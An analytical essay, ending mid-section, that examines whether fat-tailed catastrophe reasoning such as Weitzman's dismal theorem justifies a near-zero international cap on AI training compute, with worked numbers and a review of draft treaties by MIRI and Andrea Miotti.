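# Fat-tailed catastrophe losses and the case for a near-zero cap on AI training compute

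## How expected loss could be used to set a compute cap

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed an international cap because they fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and because training such a system takes a lot of specialised hardware, which governments can find and count. A treaty would have to specify the limit, and negotiators could choose it using a method from economics and decision theory. For each candidate cap, they would multiply every possible loss by its probability and add up the results to get the expected loss. They would then choose the cap with the smallest expected loss.

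Expected loss is hard to use when one of the possible losses is the end of civilisation. If no finite figure is large enough to represent that loss, the calculation seems to favour the lowest possible cap, even if catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Economists faced a similar problem with climate change. Martin Weitzman showed that under "fat-tailed" uncertainty, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse, the sacrifice worth making for the future could grow without limit.

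### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The paper is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that GPT-4 was the first.

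A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed nearly all of those models, while a cap of 10^24 would have ruled out all of them. A near-zero cap would stop practically all new training of general-purpose models.

A cap would limit training compute rather than capabilities because a developer can estimate compute before the run begins. As MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model already exists and may be impossible to contain. Inspectors can check the compute estimate by monitoring chips, and the figure tracks the money and hardware that a project needs. According to MIRI, compute also roughly correlates with capability.

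Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, and the gaps can be big. Better data or a better algorithm can let a smaller run produce the better model. A developer can also improve a finished model with post-training (further training after the main run), copy much of a large model's skill into a small one, or let a model spend more computation on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the usual cost of fine-tuning, a form of post-training, at under 1% of the original run, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". It still concludes that a training threshold is useful as a first screen, so long as governments don't rely on it alone.

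According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in late November 2026 that developers would measure partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is arguably closer to capability than a count of operations is. But developers can't measure it until they have at least partly trained the model, so this approach loses the main advantage of counting FLOP.

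### The danger threshold

There may be an amount of training compute, called the danger threshold, at which a model could cause a catastrophe. If people knew where it was, they could easily set a cap safely below it. MIRI's team writes that "nobody knows" how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other system with a truly dangerous capability.

Forecasters can use scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. The team objects that prediction error means little by itself. To estimate danger from it, a forecaster has to relate the error to test scores and then relate the test scores to real-world ability, and the second step is notoriously hard. Scaling laws also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, though both are improving quickly.

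That improvement lowers the danger threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's team imagined its agreement coming into force one to two years after publication. After two years at the low rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 before. At the high rate, it would achieve what took 3.6 × 10^27, which is 360 times the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. There is some reason to doubt the high rate. MIRI's team published the figure of 60 in December 2025 for "catch-up" progress (how fast developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability), and the title says only that the rate "might actually be" that high. But even at the low rate, a fixed cap would become three times looser every year.

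Because the danger threshold is unknown, the best anyone can do is estimate the probability that it lies below a given cap, which would let someone reach the threshold without breaking the rules. If nothing else changes, lowering the cap either reduces that probability or leaves it the same.

### Expected loss with two caps

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Take two caps, with numbers invented purely for illustration. The looser cap leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe and the stricter one leaves 1%. The stricter cap costs more, because the world forgoes more useful AI: 15 units against 3, where a unit might be a trillion dollars. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Then:

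- looser cap: 0.02 × 1,000 + 3 = 23
- stricter cap: 0.01 × 1,000 + 15 = 25

The looser cap is slightly better. If the catastrophe loss doubles to 2,000 units, the totals become 43 for the looser cap and 35 for the stricter one, making the stricter cap better.

The flip happens at a loss of 1,200 units, which is the extra cost of the stricter cap (12) divided by the probability it removes (0.01). The same division works for any pair of caps. If L is the loss from a catastrophe, the stricter cap has the lower expected loss whenever

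L > (extra cost of the stricter cap) ÷ (reduction in the probability of catastrophe).

Keep the extra cost at 12 units and let the reduction shrink:

| Reduction in probability | Loss above which the stricter cap wins |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 120 units |
| 1 percentage point | 1,200 units |
| one in a million | 12 million units |
| one in a trillion | 12 trillion units |

However tiny the reduction, some finite loss is large enough to make the stricter cap win. But each row needs its own figure, and no single finite loss covers every row that anyone could add at the bottom. Someone who wants the stricter cap to win at any probability whatever has to let the loss grow without limit. (Simply writing "infinity" for L won't do it. Both caps would then have an infinite expected loss, and the sum could no longer tell them apart.)

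### The argument for a near-zero cap

Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The loss from an AI catastrophe is unbounded: no finite figure is large enough to represent it.
2. Every cap above zero leaves some probability of that catastrophe.
3. A lower cap always leaves a smaller probability than a higher one.
4. The costs of the cap itself are finite.
5. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least expected loss.
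6. So they should set the cap as near to zero as possible.

This list specifies only that catastrophe has "some" probability. The argument's main appeal is that it doesn't require experts to agree on the figure, about which they differ widely. But this is also a reason to be wary, because its conclusion is the same whether the probability is one in ten or one in a trillion, regardless of the evidence about how dangerous AI is.

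Premise 3 requires the risk to fall every time the cap is lowered, even from 10^12 FLOP to 10^11. Ignorance about the danger threshold supports only the weaker claim that lowering the cap can't raise the risk, other things being equal. A modern phone can perform 10^12 operations in roughly a second, and anyone who is certain that a run that small could not cause a catastrophe has no reason to take that step. Other things may not stay equal, either. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that an upper limit on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still produce better models within the limit.

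Premise 4 also has a weakness. If enforcing a cap could itself cause a catastrophe, for example through war, then the potential loss is unbounded with or without the cap.

### What the draft treaties do

The people who have drafted strict caps in detail argue differently. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until it can proceed without catastrophic risk. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a size that MIRI estimates would cost around a million dollars, and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it and get approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause the run. Training below 10^22 FLOP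 would be unrestricted.

Several provisions loosen or reinforce these limits. People may keep using existing models, including those above the cap. The coalition would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips used to train AI), or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would otherwise keep lowering the danger threshold towards the cap. A technical body could revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council that initially consists of just the two powers. *Article IV* of a sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allows the council to authorise runs above 10^24, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

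MIRI says it chose 10^24 to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. Setting the threshold too low would "leave a huge amount of ...", while setting it too high would be very dangerous. The team did not think the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but they already seemed close to some of the capabilities it feared, such as automating AI research. It compares the situation to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes". Given how little anyone knows, the team wants to err on the low side.

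The comparison rightly shows that not knowing where the cliff is gives a driver no reason to keep going, but it is much less useful for deciding where to set the cap. Stopping a car takes the driver only a few minutes, so the comparison almost entirely omits the downsides of a cap. Braking also brings a car to a complete stop, whereas a cap of 10^24 FLOP still lets developers train fairly capable models. The team acknowledges that adopting its thresholds would mean "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Adopting them would also mean gambling that later illicit research will not reduce the requirement to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which training is not monitored.

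A lower cap would reduce the risk further, but it would also give up more of AI's potential value. The team wants to prevent superintelligence, not freeze AI at its present level. It expects, or at least hopes, that the unacceptable level of capability lies above the best existing models, and it keeps the cap below today's frontier as a margin for error. It also doesn't want thresholds so low that hobbyists break them by accident or that they interfere with computing unrelated to AI.

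A near-zero cap would also be very hard to enforce, because small training runs are hard to detect. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that may stay outside monitored facilities, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the team thinks someone might notice a run that long. At the same speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A ban at that level would therefore have to cover clusters of the size that a well-funded university lab owns, and governments would have to find many more of them. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which favors halting the production of training-capable chips instead, acknowledges that an evader training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

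*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Andrea Miotti drafted while at the AI company Conjecture, sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, the same headline figure that MIRI proposed two years later. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safety regulations. This lower threshold is a trigger for regulation, not an estimate of the unknown point at which models become catastrophic. The treaty is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it bans the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, with no exemption for existing models. Parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to come down as algorithms improve. An international agency could lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built and deployed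 safely. Miotti describes compute as an imperfect proxy for capability and gives no derivation for the 10^24 figure.

Neither set of numbers seems to have changed since. The version of Scher and colleagues' paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same thresholds for the same reasons. MIRI's list of the team's posts showed no revised agreement as of 24 November 2026. Miotti, who now heads the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban on superintelligence itself in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026). His 2023 treaty already contained such a ban alongside the cap, and there is no sign of a new draft with a different figure.

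Both proposals rest on a high probability of catastrophe, not on an infinite loss. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance of a civilisational catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept. They call this unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry, among others, takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. With probabilities this high, a finite loss can justify a strict cap. In the invented example above, a cap that removed ten percentage points of risk would be justified if a catastrophe caused a loss of more than 120 units, which is roughly one year of the world's economic output if a unit is a trillion dollars. But the 10% figure is for AI progress in general. An expected-loss calculation would need the share of that risk that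 a cap of 10^24 removes, which nobody can estimate with any confidence because the danger threshold is unknown.

MIRI also lists the drawbacks of its agreement: beneficial AI that the world would forgo, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, the loss of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets. It accepts these because it judges racing towards superintelligence to be riskier still, which compares one large finite loss with another. On premises 1 to 5, however, a cap of 10^23 FLOP would beat 10^24, 10^22 would beat 10^23, and hobbyists' convenience could never be a reason to stop lowering the cap. MIRI does stop, which is consistent only if the loss it fears is finite or if at some point a lower cap no longer makes anyone safer.

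## Weitzman's dismal theorem, step by step

The argument for a near-zero cap begins by assuming that the loss from a catastrophe is unbounded. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, reached a similar result for climate change without that assumption. Every future in his model involves a finite loss, and the worst futures are extremely unlikely. But when he weighted the value of extra consumption in each future by that future's probability and added up the results, the total was infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). The result depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get worse.

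### Thin and fat tails

The tails of a probability distribution are the parts far from its centre, where the extreme outcomes are. A tail is thin if probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, as in the normal distribution, or bell curve, and fat if they fall more slowly than exponentially. A typical fat tail follows a power law: each time the size of the outcome doubles, its probability falls by the same factor.

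The Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are fat. They get fatter as a number called the degrees of freedom gets lower. The table shows the chance of landing at least a given distance below the centre for a standard normal distribution and for a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom.

| Distance below the centre | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
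| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 20 | 1 in 4 × 10^88 | 1 in 930 million |

Near the centre, the Student-t and normal distributions are so alike that a few dozen observations would rarely be enough to distinguish them. Their tails are very different. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the probability of exceeding it by about 740 under the Student-t and by about 3 × 10^65 under the normal.

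The same thing happens with real climate numbers. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal distribution and a power law to the same two estimates, a 50% chance that sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. Both curves fit the available evidence equally well, but the power law gives a 1.4% chance of a sensitivity above 10°C, which is 20,000 times the normal distribution's 7 in 10 million.

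### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

Weitzman's 2009 model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, C, is unknown and is measured after subtracting all damage from climate change.

To compare rich futures with poor ones, he uses a standard utility function:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is then C^(−η). The exponent η (eta) is the relative risk aversion, which in this function is the same at every level of consumption. When consumption rises by 1%, an extra unit loses about η% of its value. Weitzman considers η = 2 plausible. At that value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them, and cutting it to a hundredth makes it worth 10,000 times as much.

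He then defines growth, Y, as the natural logarithm of C, so C = e^Y. If Y is 0, people in the future consume as much as people do today. Each drop of 2.3 in Y cuts future consumption by 90%.

The model then asks how much present consumption a society would give up to have one more unit in the future for certain. Giving up a tiny amount now costs exactly that amount of utility, because marginal utility is 1 when consumption is 1. A tiny amount delivered to the future is worth C^(−η) per unit. Since C is unknown, the society averages this over all possible futures, and then multiplies by β, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much less it cares about the future than the present. The price at which the sacrifice is just worth making is

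E[M] = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[exp(−ηY)]

where E stands for the average over possible futures. M is known in economics as the stochastic discount factor.

An invented example shows how a bad but unlikely future can dominate this price. Let β = 1 and η = 2, and suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption doubles and a 1% chance that it collapses to a hundredth of today's level. The price is 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 100.25, and the collapse contributes 100 of that.

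### When the spread is known

Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, which measures its spread. Then the price has a simple formula:

E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

This is always finite because, as Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, but the normal probability shrinks faster, like the exponential of a negative square. According to Weitzman, thousands of economics articles and books rely on formulas of this kind.

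The price is very sensitive to the spread, s. With β = 1, η = 2 and a mean of zero, it is 7.4 when s = 1, about 3,000 when s = 2 and about 66 million when s = 3. So it matters a lot whether anyone knows s.

### When the spread has to be inferred

Nobody knows the spread, so Weitzman assumes people infer it from n observations. In the climate case, he loosely thinks of each observation as the finding of one scientific or economic study, and of s as something like climate sensitivity, a multiplier that determines how large a disturbance a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.

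Bayesian inference also needs a prior, a set of probabilities for s before any data come in. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), where k stands for the strength of prior knowledge. He chooses this form because a person who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity shouldn't reach different conclusions by measuring it in different units, and only priors of this form guarantee that.

The data make some values of s more credible than others, but they never narrow it down to one. To predict Y, a Bayesian has to average the normal curves for all possible values of s, giving each the weight that the data and the prior support. The wide curves get little weight, but they contain nearly all of the extreme outcomes. The average is a Student-t distribution:

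f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (n v)]^(−(n+k)/2)

where v is the variance of the observations. Far from the centre, this falls as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k. (Weitzman gives the degrees of freedom as n + k, but his formula implies n + k − 1. Nothing depends on the difference.) Ten observations and k = 1 produce the ten-degree Student-t in the table above.

### Why the price becomes infinite

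An extra unit is worth at least as much in any future worse than a given level of Y as it is at that level. Together, those futures therefore add to the price at least their combined probability multiplied by the value of an extra unit at that level. The next table shows this product for the two distributions, with η = 2, β = 1, a centre at Y = 0 and one unit of distance equal to one unit of Y.

| Distance below the centre | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Minimum added, normal | Minimum added, Student-t |
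|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.006 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 4 × 10^−15 | 390 |
| 20 | two billionths | 2.4 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^−72 | 250 million |

The numbers approach zero in the normal column but grow without limit in the Student-t column. They grow there because the value of an extra unit rises exponentially with distance while the probability falls only polynomially, and exponential growth eventually outpaces polynomial decay. Since the price has to be larger than every number in the Student-t column, it cannot be finite.

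Neither more data nor discounting can fix this. Extra observations raise n and make the probability fall more steeply, so the problem starts further out, but it remains for any finite n. Discounting at Weitzman's suggested rate of about 1% a year multiplies the price by 0.13 over two centuries, which still leaves it infinite. The result was provocative in 2009, when climate economists were mostly arguing about the discount rate.

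The result doesn't require a normal distribution. Suppose Y is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of its centre and can never fall outside that range. If people have to infer the distance from data, their prediction still has a power-law tail, because they can't be certain where the limit is. η doesn't have to be constant either, as long as it stays above zero when consumption becomes very small. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits the general result about tails to a 1999 dissertation by Michael Schwarz, and the infinite price for certain fat-tailed distributions to a 2001 note by John Geweke. According to Millner, Weitzman's contribution was to combine them and work out what they meant for climate change.

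### Where the fat tail comes from

Millner points out that the prediction has a power-law tail because the prior for s has one. He finds no good argument that ignorance about consumption growth must take this form, or even that growth has a single scale parameter, as the model requires. Maximum entropy, a rival method of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior, under which the probability of large values of s falls much faster. Millner says the resulting prediction would be thin-tailed.

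That is true on his definition, which counts only polynomial tails as fat, but the price is still infinite. For a known spread the price is proportional to exp(½η²s²), as in the formula above. Under an exponential prior, the probability of a large spread falls only as exp(−s), which is too slow to offset the square in the exponent, so the average over all spreads is infinite. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds under either prior. Someone who wants a finite price while keeping the normal distribution has to rule out large spreads almost completely, for instance by assuming that s can't exceed 2. But then the answer depends heavily on that limit, since the price at s = 3 is about 22,000 times the price at s = 2.

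### The lowest survivable consumption

An infinite price is no help to anyone who has to decide on a budget. Weitzman makes the price finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, D (for "death"), below which society does not survive. He adjusts the utility function so that utility is zero at D and below:

U(C; D) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1−η)

Weitzman infers D from λ (lambda), the value-of-civilisation parameter, which is the rate at which society would trade consumption against the probability of its own end. He calls λ a "VSL-like parameter", after the value of a statistical life. Economists calculate that value from the small risks people take for money. If workers demand an extra $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million.

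For λ, imagine that society faces a small probability q of ending, and let A(q) be the extra consumption that would exactly make up for it:

(1 − q) U(1 + A(q); D) = U(1; D)

λ is the slope of A at q = 0, that is, the compensation per unit of probability when the probability is tiny. Solving for it gives λ = U(1; D). When η = 2 this becomes λ = 1/D − 1, or equivalently D = 1/(1 + λ).

Weitzman puts the value of an individual life very roughly at 100 times consumption per person, which would make D about 1% of today's consumption. He presumes the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, is much higher, and he also tries λ = 1,000, which lowers D to 0.1%. World output is roughly $15,000 per person a year, so 0.1% is about $15, which nobody could live on. D is better understood as a way to put λ into the equations than as an estimate of what people need to survive.

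With the minimum in place, an extra unit is worth at most D^(−η), which is about 10,000 for λ = 100 and about a million for λ = 1,000. The price of a sure unit is therefore finite for any given λ. Weitzman proves that, for any fixed amount of data and prior knowledge, this price grows without limit as λ does.

### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

In Weitzman's one numerical example, if λ = 1,000, η = 2 and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.005, society should be willing to pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid it.

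He doesn't show the working, but it follows from his equations. Let w be the share of consumption that society would pay to remove the catastrophe entirely. At the most it would pay, it is indifferent between having 1 − w for certain and keeping everything with a probability q of ending:

U(1 − w; D) = (1 − q) U(1; D)

For η = 2 this simplifies to

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

The 83% in the table below is Weitzman's own. The formula and the other percentages are calculated from his equations.

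| λ | Share worth paying if q = 0.005 | Share worth paying if q is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

This example has one catastrophe with one known probability, so it doesn't involve a fat tail. The 83% comes from combining a fairly high probability with a very large λ, and can be calculated without the dismal theorem.

The share of consumption worth paying depends only on the product qλ. For any fixed λ, it therefore shrinks towards zero as the catastrophe becomes less likely, which would not happen with an infinite loss. A one-in-a-million risk would justify spending 83% of consumption only if λ were 5 million. As with the loss L in the two-cap example, no finite λ is large enough to justify such spending at every probability. Anyone who uses Weitzman's model to defend a near-zero cap also has to defend a value of λ.

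That value is very hard to pin down. In 2011 Weitzman tried a cruder calculation. American studies put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. He multiplied this by a 1-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming, which he supposed would amount to the death of humanity, and got about ten years' income per person. He noted that the result should be lower because the disaster would be centuries away, and higher, perhaps considerably, because the death of humanity is worse than the death of one person. He presented the calculation mainly to show how hard it is to find an upper limit.

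### The climate figures of 2009

To apply the theorem to climate change, Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme warming from 22 published studies of climate sensitivity. Treating all the studies as equally credible, he put the chance that sensitivity is above 7°C at about 5% and the chance that it is above 10°C at about 1%.

He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gases from permafrost and soils. In a standard formula, sensitivity equals 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming causes further warming. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. One study suggested that the extra gases would add 0.067 to g, raising a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these down and settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, in about two centuries. He called the figures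 "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Climate scientists have since lowered the top of the range. In its latest full assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers it very likely (a 90% chance) that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C (cited in Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*). If half of the remaining 10% lies above that range, the level that sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding has dropped from 7°C to about 5°C. The estimated chance of exceeding 4.5°C has changed less. On Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, scientists behind a major 2020 assessment put it at 6 to 18%, a range that includes the 15% Weitzman used in 2011.

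Scientists still disagree about the upper end of climate sensitivity. Boardman and colleagues mention a 2025 paper by James Hansen and others that argues for 4.5°C. Rovang's newsletter article *Climate Sensitivity* contrasts an earlier Hansen estimate of 4.8°C with the 2.1 to 4.1°C that Cooper and colleagues got from the same ice-age evidence after correcting for the geographical pattern of warming. Boardman and colleagues estimated a related quantity, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Including the record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised their estimate only slightly, to 1.8°C, with a range of 1.3 to 2.3°C.

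So Weitzman's 5% and 1% now look too high, at least for the part that comes from climate sensitivity. But none of the newer ranges gives a probability for 10 or 20°C, and he argued that we can learn little about extreme outcomes from evidence about ordinary ones.

A fat tail for temperature also does not guarantee a fat tail for consumption. Weitzman took the damage formula from William Nordhaus's DICE, a leading climate-economy model, and applied it to 10°C of warming, far beyond the temperatures Nordhaus designed it for. The formula gave a loss of just 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, even a fat tail for temperature hardly matters. Weitzman found the 19% figure unconvincing, but no one has evidence for a better one.

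Millner notes that a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully. In a simple model he describes, warming by any given date stays below a ceiling no matter how high the sensitivity is. But he adds that the theorem applies again if some finite temperature would reduce consumption to zero, since the world would then have some chance of eventually reaching it.

### What Weitzman thought the theorem meant

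Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the share of consumption worth spending on climate change approaches 100% as λ grows, but he immediately denied recommending that the world spend everything it has. He described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether following it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He said he didn't know and didn't think anyone else did. He thought the theorem favoured more caution about emissions, but he couldn't say how much more.

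Weitzman also didn't think the theorem applied equally to every possible disaster. His list of other catastrophes included asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He wanted economists to judge each case by how much people already know about it. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, which keeps that tail thin. With genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried out countless mutations, so a new one is unlikely to take over the wild. He felt none of the other threats was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition". He was writing in 2009 and did not analyze the computer case.

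By 2011 Weitzman was calling infinity a "side show". Critics had objected, among other things, that an infinite price for the first tiny unit doesn't imply unlimited total spending. He replied that the real issue was "nonrobustness", meaning that the recommendation changes drastically with uncheckable assumptions about extreme outcomes. He wanted economists to be more modest about their estimates and to study the extremes more closely. He also wanted research into emergency measures, such as cooling the planet artificially, that could thin the tail quickly if things went badly.

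### His objection to cut-offs

An economist can easily remove the infinity by limiting how bad an outcome can be, choosing a utility function that avoids the problem, or ignoring every future below some tiny probability. Weitzman objected that each fix replaces infinity with a finite number whose size depends on where the economist happened to set the limit.

The two distributions from earlier show what he meant. Under the same assumptions, if we leave out every future more than 5 units below the centre, the price is 7.38 for the normal distribution and about 20 for the Student-t. Moving the cut-off to 10 units changes these prices to 7.39 and about 400, and moving it to 20 units changes them to 7.39 and about 85 million. An economist can therefore put the cut-off almost anywhere and get nearly the same answer if the tail is thin, but the choice largely determines the answer if the tail is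 fat.

Weitzman thought a limit on the damage could be justified only by strong prior knowledge that the damage can't exceed it. For example, if a risk affects only a small part of a society's wealth, the rest is safe however badly things go. He didn't think anyone had such knowledge about climate change.

His own minimum, D, is also a cut-off, and he called it ad hoc. His defence was that it at least connects to something economists have tried to measure. That is fair, but it means his real complaint is about limits that nobody states or justifies. The huge numbers come from futures in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive. At 10 units below the centre, the average person would have less than a dollar a year, and at 20 units practically nothing. The value of an extra unit of consumption has no ordinary meaning when nobody is alive. These futures represent human extinction in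 the equations, and how much weight they should get depends on how bad extinction would be, which can't be determined from the shape of a probability distribution.

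## In what sense an AI catastrophe could be an unbounded loss

Weitzman's equations leave open how bad human extinction would be. Anyone who argues for a near-zero cap therefore needs some other reason to treat the loss as unbounded, and "unbounded" could mean three things:

- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing.
- The size of the loss has a very fat tail. Extinction might prevent a trillion future lives or a trillion trillion, and the larger figures don't become unlikely fast enough to keep the average finite.
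- Extinction is infinitely bad by stipulation.

Stipulating that extinction is infinitely bad makes the statistics unnecessary, because even a known one-in-a-trillion chance of it would then have an infinite expected loss, whatever the tails look like. But unlike the other two claims, the stipulation isn't supported by an argument, so someone who thinks the loss is enormous but finite has no reason to accept it.

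### Extra consumption and total loss

The dismal theorem relies on the claim about extra consumption, which doesn't by itself make the total loss infinite. The total loss is unlimited only if relative risk aversion is at least 1. If it is 0.5, utility is 2√C, and the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption C approaches zero, but falling from today's level of 1 to zero lowers utility by only 2. If it is 2, utility is −1/C, and the loss has no limit. Falling to 1% of today's consumption lowers utility by 99, and falling to 0.01% lowers it by 9,999.

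Even when the loss is unlimited, people may not want to sacrifice much to avoid it. Suppose people today can store goods that are certain to reach people in the future, who have a 1% chance of having nothing and a 99% chance of having as much as people today. The first stored unit is infinitely valuable because it might go to someone with nothing. But with a relative risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, people today should store only about 13% of their consumption. Millner proves that under mild conditions the best amount to store is always less than everything, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee delivery in the case of climate change. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive the goods.

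### The zero-consumption shortcut

Millner also gives a much shorter argument for an infinite loss. If relative risk aversion is at least 1 near zero consumption, utility at zero is minus infinity, so any positive probability of exactly zero consumption, even one in a trillion, makes expected welfare minus infinity. This requires no fat tail, prior or data, but in the climate case it does require a temperature at which the economy produces nothing. The AI case looks easier, since a system that killed everyone would reduce human consumption to zero.

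The shortcut wrongly treats extinction as the most extreme form of poverty. The utility function falls towards minus infinity to represent the misery of living people as they run out of everything, but extinction leaves nobody to be miserable. Millner himself calls it "manifestly absurd" to consider zero consumption without allowing for a change in population.

Weitzman avoids the problem by setting utility to zero at and below D, his minimum level of consumption. This makes death a finite loss, but nothing in his model can then be worse than extinction. Some AI catastrophes might be worse, for example if a system took control and kept people alive in lasting misery.

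### The deaths of everyone alive

If extinction is bad only because it kills the people now alive, the loss is very large but finite. Weitzman roughly values a life at 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With 8 billion people and world output of about $15,000 each, the loss is $12,000 trillion, or 12,000 units in the earlier two-cap example. The stricter cap in that example cost 12 units more than the looser one, so it would be worth having if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. At the American figure of $10 million per life, the loss is about 80,000 units and the break-even point is about 1 in 6,700. These figures could justify very expensive precautions, but a stricter cap would still have to reduce the probability of catastrophe enough to justify its cost.

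Probably no amount of money could compensate a person for certain death, but that doesn't make death infinitely bad, because extra money soon adds little utility. In Weitzman's utility function, with a relative risk aversion of 2 and a life worth 100 times yearly consumption, a person today has a utility of 100 and a dead person has zero. Unlimited wealth would raise the living person's utility only to 101. That person should therefore refuse any sum in exchange for a risk of death above 1 in 101, even though dying would lower their utility by only 100.

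So an unbounded loss needs a further premise about value. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, mention that extinction would destroy humanity's history and heritage, and its future, as well as the people alive. It is hard to see why the heritage would be worth more than any finite amount. The future is a better candidate for unbounded value, because it could contain far more people than are alive today.

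### People who never come to exist

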